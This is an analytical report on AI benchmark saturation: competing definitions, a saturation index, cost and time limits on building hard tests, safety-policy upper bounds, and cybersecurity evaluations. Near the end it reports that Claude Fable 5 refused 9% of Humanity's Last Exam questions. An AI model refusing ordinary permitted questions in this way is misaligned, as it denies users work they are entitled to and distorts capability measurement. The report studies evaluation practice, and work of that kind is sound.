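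| Epoch AI's office tasks | Well-defined tasks pass, open-ended ones keep failing | Open-ended tasks pass a year or two after the well-defined ones |
| Work without a verifier | Falls further behind checkable work | Follows checkable work at a steady distance |

The last row matters most for forecasting. If work without a verifier stays a year or two behind, forecasters can still extrapolate from checkable tasks by adding the delay. If the delay keeps growing, very good results in mathematics and programming will be a poor guide to when AI can do the rest. Current evidence doesn't settle this, because most tests of open-ended work are less than two years old and few have scores for several generations of models under the same conditions.

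## What benchmark saturation is and how common it is

Forecasters need benchmarks that can still distinguish the best models after several generations to find out whether AI is falling further behind on open-ended work. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. They disagree about how to tell when a benchmark is saturated, and estimates of how many are depend on the definition.

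### Three definitions

Under the human-level definition, a benchmark is saturated once AI matches people on it. Under the threshold definition, it is saturated once the best model passes a fixed score, usually 80% or 90%. Under the separation definition, it is saturated once the best models' scores are too close together to show which is better.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is saturated by some definitions but not others. Specialists with doctorates get about 65% in their own field, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared the five best programming models as of March 2026. All five scored above 80% on GPQA Diamond, so it was saturated by the human-level definition and by an 80% threshold. But their scores spanned 9.1 points, or about 18 questions, so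 the test could still help someone choose between them.

The disagreement is reversed for the same five models on SWE-bench Verified. They all scored about 80%, well short of a 90% threshold, but their scores were within 1.3 points of each other, a difference of six or seven tasks out of 500.

By September 2026, GPQA Diamond was saturated by every definition. The top five models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) score between 93.94% and 95.45%, a difference of three questions, and Vals AI has archived the test.

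The human-level definition is useful for judging whether AI can do a task as well as people, but many benchmarks have no reliable human baseline. The definition is also a poor guide to whether a test is still useful for comparing models. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, but tournaments between them still have clear winners.

A score threshold is easy to apply, and announcements often use "saturated" in this sense. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 98%. But one model's score can't show that the leading models perform equally well. Earlier in the year, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Under an 80% threshold, the test would have counted as saturated even though two of the best models were still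 about 13 points apart.

The separation definition is the most useful of the three for forecasting, but it is also the hardest to apply because it requires an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Saturation and stagnation

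*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to the separation definition. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score the test allows. If they are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

The difference matters because a stagnated benchmark can become useful again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example in slides for the same paper. Models clustered at low scores for years, until reasoning models arrived and the scores spread out. A forecaster who had dropped the benchmark because it no longer seemed useful would have missed one of the clearest signs of that advance.

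It is often impossible to tell whether models have stagnated or a benchmark is saturated, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. When five models score 80% on SWE-bench Verified, they look stagnated if a perfect programmer could score 100%, but the benchmark looks nearly saturated if faulty tasks limit that programmer to about 84%. Models may stagnate because they share a weakness, because the scores are too noisy to show real differences, or because they all exploit the same accidental pattern in the questions.

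### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the separation definition into a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from a benchmark's public ranking:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, from s₁ for the best to s₅ for the fifth.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with a smaller effective number, n_eff = n^α. The usual setting is α = 0.5, which makes n_eff the square root of n.
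3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores, which is roughly how far apart they could be by chance: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff].
4. Divide the actual gap by this error to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and then calculate the index as exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

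Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%. With α = 0.5, the 2,500 items count as 50. The standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.1056) / 50], or about 6 percentage points. The four-point gap is then two thirds of the standard error, and the index is exp(−0.67²), or about 0.64. But the result depends heavily on α:

| α | Effective items | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Category |
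| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 42.3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Moderate |
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 4.7 | Practically 0 | Very low |

So the same five models on the same test can make it look almost fully saturated or not saturated at all.

Ordinary statistics would use α = 1, since every item provides some information. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise get tiny standard errors. Another reason to avoid α = 1 is that five equally good models will rarely get exactly equal scores. With α = 1, if only chance separated them, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.07. A benchmark that cannot separate these models would then count as having low saturation.

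Setting α to 0.5 avoids this problem but exaggerates the uncertainty on large tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. With α = 0.5, R is 1.23, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require for a statistically clear difference. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap is almost nine standard errors, so an R of 1.23 does not mean the models were equally good.

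In the paper's sensitivity check, raising α from 0.5 to 1 leaves the order of the 60 benchmarks from most to least saturated much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of them (18.3%) stay in the same category. Setting α to 0 keeps 14 in the same category, and using the top three models instead of the top five keeps 29. Most benchmarks that change category move to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

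These are some of the paper's results with the usual settings:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
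| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its top scores are only about 79%. By the paper's definitions, it may well be stagnated, but the index can't show this because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The formula also tends to give stagnated tests a higher index, since chance variation is greatest for scores near 50%. With 2,500 items, a four-point gap between scores of 52% and 48% gives an index of 0.85, while the same gap between 92% and 88% gives 0.64.

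Majumdar sorted benchmarks by both their index and their best score, which separates the two cases better. The mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing tests also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. Tests with this combination either have stagnated or have a ceiling far below 100%.

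### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable rankings, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks, including age, size and who wrote the questions.

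Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. Setting α to 1 could only lower the count of 29, because a larger effective sample always reduces the index. The count also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. A fair summary is that leading models had very similar scores on about half of popular text benchmarks. Amin overstates the problem by describing it as documented "across half of all active benchmarks", because the 60 are mostly well-known tests that developers chose to report.

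Old rankings are another source of error. MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and MATH-500 used to be standard benchmarks, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no scores on either. The paper warns that developers may drop a test because of cost or marketing as well as saturation. Once they do, the five highest public scores can belong to models that are no longer the best.

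### Age and size

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index was 0.51 in the newer group and 0.60 in the older one. Neither difference was statistically significant. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, chance alone would often produce a 12-point gap in either direction.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, so it probably does matter. They suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test. A simpler explanation is that people wrote older tests for weaker models, which made them easier from the start. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. More surprisingly, many new benchmarks are already saturated, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a useful test.

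Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items. With scores of 92% and 88%, a test of 100 items has an index of 0.91 and a test of 10,000 items has an index of 0.41. More items do make small differences easier to detect, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

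### Private test data and open-ended answers

Many benchmark designers keep their test items secret, hoping the test will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. This is plausible, but their sample had only four private benchmarks.

If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among the four private ones would fall from about two to about one. Chance alone would still produce two or more about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

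ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence that secret tests can saturate, because three models got nearly perfect scores on its secret games in the adapted setup. Secrecy makes a high score more trustworthy, but it can't prevent models from getting better at the task.

The study also found similar saturation in its 28 benchmarks with fixed choices and its 31 with open-ended answers. The two groups were similar in age, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one for private data. But with about 30 benchmarks in each group, it could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

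Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Akhtar and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for age, a benchmark's citation count had little relation to how saturated it was.

### Expert-written questions

The conference abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* states that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from large numbers of online workers, but the paper's evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. If the claim is right, designers have a good reason to pay for experts.

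Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and age differed significantly between types. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated tests were less saturated at comparable ages, but in a sample of 60, only a few benchmarks of each type are close enough in age to compare. They acknowledge that age could still explain part of the difference in saturation.

Another possible explanation is that expert-written tests last longer only because they are harder. Designers usually hire experts to get hard questions, so models tend to start with lower scores on these tests and have more room to improve.

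Evidence from individual benchmarks is mixed. The paper lists MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as written by experts, and the top models now score nearly the same on both. It cites ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years, but the first version of ARC-AGI is now saturated too.

A convincing study would have experts and online workers write questions on the same subjects at the same time, match the questions for initial difficulty, and test several generations of models on both sets. Until someone does this, the main argument for using experts is the quality of their questions, which matters whether or not the benchmark takes longer to saturate.

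### Earlier and narrower counts

A much larger study came out just before ChatGPT. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. They took the benchmarks with enough history and grouped the curves of record scores by shape:

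| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The third group is the best evidence that plateaus are often temporary. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39% rose sharply afterwards, and some of the others may have done so since 2022.

The method can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from its own lowest score to its highest, so a plateau at 60% looks the same as one at 99%. They also point out that a curve can flatten because researchers lose interest. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so neglect was at least as common as saturation.

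Missing later records could have made some benchmarks look as if they had reached a plateau. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the repository contained only about a third of record results.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used the threshold definition. They looked at 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported scores, and counted one as saturated if any of these companies' models had reached 80%. They found that 27 were saturated, most of them in mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Programming and tool use were harder for the models.

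Most of the unsaturated benchmarks in this study were recent. Of the 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two from earlier, both tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but their own figures don't support this. Even if all 27 saturated benchmarks were released before 2025, there would be 37 benchmarks from that period, ten of them unsaturated. The conclusion would be right for benchmarks released before 2024.

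Deveci and Ataman's study and Akhtar and colleagues' both put the share at about half (27 of 52 and 29 of 60), but the agreement is mostly a coincidence because they define saturation differently. A benchmark with scores of 95%, 85% and 75% counts only in Deveci and Ataman's total, while one on which every leading model scores 60% can count only in Akhtar and colleagues'. The different definitions may also explain why age mattered so much more in one study. As models improve, scores on an old test will almost certainly pass a fixed threshold at some point, but the gap between the top models can be small even on a new test if the companies are closely matched.

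### When saturation is good news

If a test is valid and covers everything people want from an ability, saturation means the problem is solved. For example, all pocket calculators get the same score on simple sums, and nobody wants a harder test of them. Buyers can then choose on price. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.44% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.43%. The Google model costs $0.75 per million input tokens and the Anthropic model costs $10, so someone who only needed answers to questions like these would have little reason to pay more.

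Few people need only that, and the same ranking would be misleading for other work. Fable 5.1 ranks ninth, although it was one of the two best models on Epoch AI's office tasks.

Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in ways that matter. On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2%, with four wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.2%, with nine. The test is too small to show whether the difference is real, but if it is, Claude Opus 4 makes more than twice as many mistakes as o3, which would matter in work where each mistake is expensive. Before treating saturation as success, one should check whether the remaining errors come from the models or from the answer key.

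Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst when a test has known faults, because it creates false confidence that AI has mastered the ability being tested. They consider regulation especially vulnerable, since officials often can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as quickly as the tests go out of date. Of the 60 popular benchmarks in their study, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination, and these were more saturated than the other 20. They were also older, so the faults may not explain the saturation. Even so, a saturated benchmark is more likely than an unsaturated one to have a known fault, so a high score on it needs more checking.

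## Whether usable hard benchmarks are running out

Leading models have very similar scores on about half of popular text benchmarks, which would hardly matter if researchers could always build new ones. But current models must fail much of a replacement, someone must be able to grade the answers reliably, its developers must finish it before models can pass it, and someone must pay for it.

"Running out of benchmarks" can mean a shortage of hard tasks, of ways to grade them, of time or of money, and evidence of one shortage is not evidence of the others. For example, people can easily think of tasks that AI can't do. Running a hospital for a year is probably one, but nobody could repeat that test for every new model or agree on how to grade it.

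### The argument from cost and time

The pessimistic argument, as people who test AI were making it in early 2026, has four premises:

1. A test can show the limits of the best models only if they can't do many of its tasks.
2. As models improve, tasks they can't do take human experts longer, so writing, checking and timing those tasks costs more.
3. Longer tasks also take longer to turn into a finished test.
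4. Models keep improving while the developers work.

If all four are true, new tests get steadily more expensive and go out of date sooner, until nobody will pay for them or models can pass them on the day of release.

A calculation for METR's time-horizon tasks shows how large the costs can get. Suppose METR added 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and timed two people on each:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

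Successful human attempts at a new set of METR tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts in METR's original study. At $150 an hour, they would cost $480,000. If one attempt failed for every one that succeeded, and took as long, the total would be $960,000. Paying people to write the tasks could easily push the cost past a million dollars. By comparison, GPQA's 448 science questions cost about $100,000 in 2023, or roughly $220 each, and many academics found even that shocking.

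The cost also grows quickly. METR's measured time horizons have lengthened about 6.9-fold a year since 2023. If tasks have to lengthen at the same rate to stay hard, the 32-hour tasks would need to take 221 hours after one year and 1,500 hours after two. Timing 100 attempts would cost about $7 million at the first length and $48 million at the second.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. A hundred people can work on different tasks at once, but one person needs about nine months for a 1,500-hour task, and the models' time horizon would double twice in that period. Timing people becomes too slow once a task takes them as long as the horizon takes to double, which is about 750 working hours at the rate since 2023. Starting from 32 hours in April 2026, tasks would reach that length in late 2027. At the faster rate that METR measured from models released since 2024, timing would become too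 slow in spring 2027.

This limit applies only to tests that need data on how long a person would take. FrontierMath Erdős does not need this data, because a computer can check a proof without it.

### Upper bounds in safety policies

Forecasters can tolerate a gap of a few months between good tests. AI companies' safety policies are more vulnerable, because they use low scores as evidence that a model is safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that require stronger precautions once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. To avoid those precautions, a company has to show that its model falls short. The reasoning goes like this:

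1. Any model that could do the dangerous thing could also do the test task.
2. This model fails the test task, even when testers try to get the best out of it.
3. So this model can't do the dangerous thing.

The test task must therefore be too hard for the model but no harder than the dangerous task itself. As models get closer to the dangerous ability, fewer tasks meet both conditions, and a bigger budget can't create more of them.

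Other hard tests don't help with this. GPT-6 Astra failed to settle 66 of the 68 conjectures in its official run on FrontierMath Erdős, but breaking into a company's network doesn't require settling conjectures, so step 1 is false for that danger. Step 2 is also fragile. On ARC-AGI-3, a model with an official score of 7.8% reached 95% on the public games when other researchers gave it a better setup.

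In February 2026, Anthropic had trouble establishing an upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities because the model reached the top of the tests that the company had used to rule out the next risk level for earlier models. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that Claude could not take over the whole job of a junior colleague working remotely. The researchers knew both the job and the model, so their opinion has some value, but outsiders can't rerun the survey as they can a benchmark.

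One forecast from April 2026 was that, at the current pace of progress, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models by mid-2027. The forecast could be right even if models still scored low on many of those benchmarks, as long as none of them tested the relevant abilities. It could also be right because the models had become dangerous, in which case more accurate benchmarks could only confirm the danger.

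### How long three hard exams lasted

If usable benchmarks are running out, even carefully made tests should be lasting less and less time. Three of the best-known exams give only partial support for this:

| Exam | Released | Best score at release | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | 39% | 96.0% on its Diamond subset, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 87%, June 2026 |
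| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 65.0% with tools, September 2026 |

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said that GPQA lasted about two years, until it saturated in the winter of 2025. Others say it lasted little more than a year, mostly because they define saturation differently. OpenAI's o1 passed the human experts' score in September 2024, ten months after GPQA's release, but leading models still had clearly different scores on it in March 2026.

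Reasoning models quickly saturated some mathematics tests but not GPQA. Burnham attributes this to the effort that went into GPQA. Experts reviewed one another's questions and tried to answer questions from outside their own fields, which showed, for example, that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. The explanation is reasonable, but one long-lived test is weak evidence that effort makes tests last.

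Models initially scored very low on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because its developers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer (Phan et al., 2025). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions advanced to expert review, and 2,500 questions made the final set.

Selection like this can make a test look harder than it is. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of the proposed questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If the developers keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score zero and B will score 80%, although the two are equally good. In practice, models tend to make similar mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, which came out too late to be used as a filter, also scored under 10%. The questions were therefore hard for that generation of models, but the first scores are still a poor starting point for a trend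 line.

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly also concentrates errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the faulty question passes the filter. If 5% of 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%. Expert reviewers would then have to catch these errors, and they seem to have missed many. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

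Claude Fable 5.1 has the best recent score, 65.0%, in a table OpenAI published in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Both models could use tools, unlike the models in the first tests, so part of the rise may come from the tools. The exam can still distinguish these two models, but nobody knows how much room is left for higher scores. If a fifth of the answer key were wrong, for example, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 80%.

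Models improved quickly on FrontierMath, which had even more errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and suggested that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder.

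Progress on Tier 4, the hardest part, was faster still. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026. In September, Astra scored 97.6%, missing one of the 41 private problems. Later that month, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

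Part of the rise came from corrections. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. In June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Its changelog shows errors in easier problems as well as the hardest ones, with 123 corrections and five removals among the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%), compared with 38% in Tier 4.

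Some of the errors were probably harmless. If every faulty problem were unsolvable as written, models could have solved at most 58% of the test. Together they had already solved 57% by October 2025, which would be almost every sound problem. That is unlikely, since the best single model still scored only 40.7% at the end of the year.

Even so, expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and Epoch AI's cautious estimate of the error rate was about a quarter of the share it eventually had to fix. People find it hardest to check answers at the level of difficulty where they need new tests. Better models can help, because an answer key is suspect if several strong models independently agree on a different answer. But that method works only once models can solve the problem, which is too late for a test meant to show what they can't do.

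The three exams show that careful tests can still last much longer than a few months. FrontierMath's first three tiers took about 19 months to reach 87%, and Humanity's Last Exam still had room for higher scores after 20 months. But these exams are famous partly because they lasted, so a typical test probably doesn't last as long. Exam questions also haven't become much more expensive. The prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set, slightly less than GPQA's cost per question. Costs have risen steeply mainly for long agent tasks.

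### Replies from people who build benchmarks

Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks for Epoch AI, accept that hard tests are getting more expensive. But Adamczewski argues that they are also getting more valuable, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other test were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something everyone wanted. Burnham suggests thinking of the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue.

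By that standard, the cost is tiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so a million-dollar set of human timings would be about 0.003% of it. Even the $48 million version would be less than 0.2%. The companies being tested could therefore afford hard tests, but independent groups don't have that revenue and may still be unable to.

The replies about time are weaker. Adamczewski guesses that AI makes him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, though he adds that people are bad at estimating this. The best models gain about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, so cutting a six-month project to three would mean they gain about 3.5 fewer points while the benchmark is being built. That is useful, but it is a one-time gain unless the speed-up keeps growing.

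AI also helps least with the hardest part of building a benchmark. Burnham says that finding suitable problems is the bottleneck for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and that AI isn't good at it. METR's November test of how well models design evaluations suggested the same.

Working in parallel helps more. Many mathematicians can write problems at the same time. Adamczewski worked mostly alone to build MirrorCode, in which models have to recreate existing programs without seeing their code, and he thinks three engineers would have greatly sped up the work. But Burnham reviews every submission to Open Problems himself, which limits how much extra contributors can help. Extra people also can't shorten a single attempt at a months-long task.

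MirrorCode is a good example of premise 4. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models saturated many of its early tasks while he was still developing it. By May, the hardest task they could definitely do was recreating a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines. He guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

Burnham is less worried than the pessimists about running out of usable hard benchmarks. He thinks a test can be useful even if models score 100% on the day it comes out, because it turns a vague impression that AI has improved into a definite result. But a saturated test can't put an upper bound on what models can do, so this argument is a better answer for forecasters than for people who write safety policies. He also recommends trying a few of the hardest tasks on current models before building the rest. This would avoid spending money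 on tests that are already too easy, although it can't prevent models from catching up later.

His broadest reply to the claim that hard tasks are running out is that a benchmark is possible wherever someone spends half a day trying to get AI to do a useful task and fails. The office tasks that Hong gave to models in November are an example.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra also suggests that plenty of hard tests remain. Excluding safety tests and combined indexes, 18 of Astra's 32 results are below 80%. Several of the 18 come from newer versions of older tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%) and OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), so test developers have been able to make their tests harder. The table may overstate how many hard tests there are, because a company has some reason to prefer tests on which its new model can show an improvement. At least five of the 18 results come from OpenAI's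 internal tests, which outsiders can't easily check.

Researchers can find model failures even among very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to succeed on all four prompts in a group of similar prompts, the average fell to 85.8%.

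The stricter rule accounts for most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four prompts in a row right about 89% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Strict scoring leaves more room to measure improvement on a nearly saturated test and matters to people who need reliable systems, but it doesn't identify tasks that models can't do at all.

The reply is weakest on grading. Experts disagree about what counts as success on some tasks that AI fails, such as open-ended research. Even written proofs take a lot of expert time to grade. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, thirty reviewers spent two days grading five AI systems' solutions to ten problems, which is 60 person-days for at most 50 solutions. GPT-6 Astra had produced its ten solutions for $36 in total.

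The reviewers found little that the systems couldn't do. The best system answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and each problem was solved by at least one system. To set harder problems, a team would have to find mathematicians who had solved them but not yet published the answers, and then spend even more time checking longer proofs.

So the replies refute the strongest claim, that nobody will be able to make a test that AI fails. They also weaken the claim about cost, but only for those with large budgets. They are weakest against the claims about time and reliable grading. Apart from the reply about cost, they barely address the shortage of upper bounds.

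### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a field where existing tests have become too easy for models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). By late 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated".

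Slater sells AI-based security testing, and his agents had extra training and help from human experts. Others had scored lower, with a best published result of 82% on the public benchmark Cybench at the end of 2025. But attackers can also give models extra training, so Slater's higher figure is more relevant to safety.

Most of these tests used isolated puzzles or software flaws that programmers had already fixed. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more realistic test using two simulated networks, one with a 32-step attack on a company and one with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed both attacks, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every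 Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*.

Before that, the institute had found that performance rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. A low score at one budget was therefore an upper bound on the model's performance only for people who could spend no more. A government or criminal group with ten times as much money might have got much further with the same model.

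Saturation also misled people comparing models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview used tests on which both scored near the maximum. The two models looked similar, although Mythos was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Some testers added to the confusion by using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

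Developers have been able to build harder tests in this field. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that the model had seen these flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws that had appeared in the previous three months. Astra's success rate on that version was 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5% on the new version.

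Familiarity with the old flaws may explain much of the difference, but newer software may also be harder to attack, and the two versions may measure success somewhat differently. Whatever the reason, the new test distinguishes between the two models, and building it required only recent flaws, which appear all the time.

Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, and human experts found that, without its safeguards, it could break into well-protected web browsers. OpenAI has concluded that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy. Given this evidence, 39% is not a reassuring upper bound. In cybersecurity, the pessimists' forecast is coming true mainly because AI has acquired the dangerous ability. Harder tests can still help compare models and measure how fast the danger grows, but they can no longer show that the strongest models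 are harmless.

### What independent testers can afford

Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Models would have to find and use serious flaws that nobody had published. To build the test, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, before the cost of running it.

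One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find the flaws itself. Astra's two discoveries show that this can work. But a test made from flaws a model found can't show what that model is unable to find, so it would be more useful for measuring weaker models.

Other kinds of expert test also need money and contacts. The consultancy SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to produce just 206 tasks for its benchmark GDPx, which covers 11 fields including chip design and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). That averages about 19 tasks per field, too few to detect small differences between models within a field.

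Testers outside the companies are also short of time and access. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release, instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers who can't afford enough attempts, or who run out of time, will tend to report lower scores than the model could reach, which is dangerous if those scores are treated as an upper bound on its abilities.

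Company rules can hinder testing even when a good benchmark exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made retention of data from users' requests mandatory. ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its secret questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. It has since listed scores for the model. The same article reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in an independent test, despite refusing 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the model correctly answered 58% of the questions it attempted, and the 53% score understates its ability.

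Funding from AI companies can cover the cost of hard benchmarks, but it creates a conflict of interest. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. FrontierMath might not have existed without that money, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results and could study problems that its competitors had never seen.

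## Tests that can stay informative for longer

How long a benchmark stays informative depends on its design as well as its budget. Most reasoning benchmarks used to share four features. Their tasks used only text, the tasks took human experts at most several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts did better than AI. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called this combination obsolete and advised designers to drop at least one of the four features.

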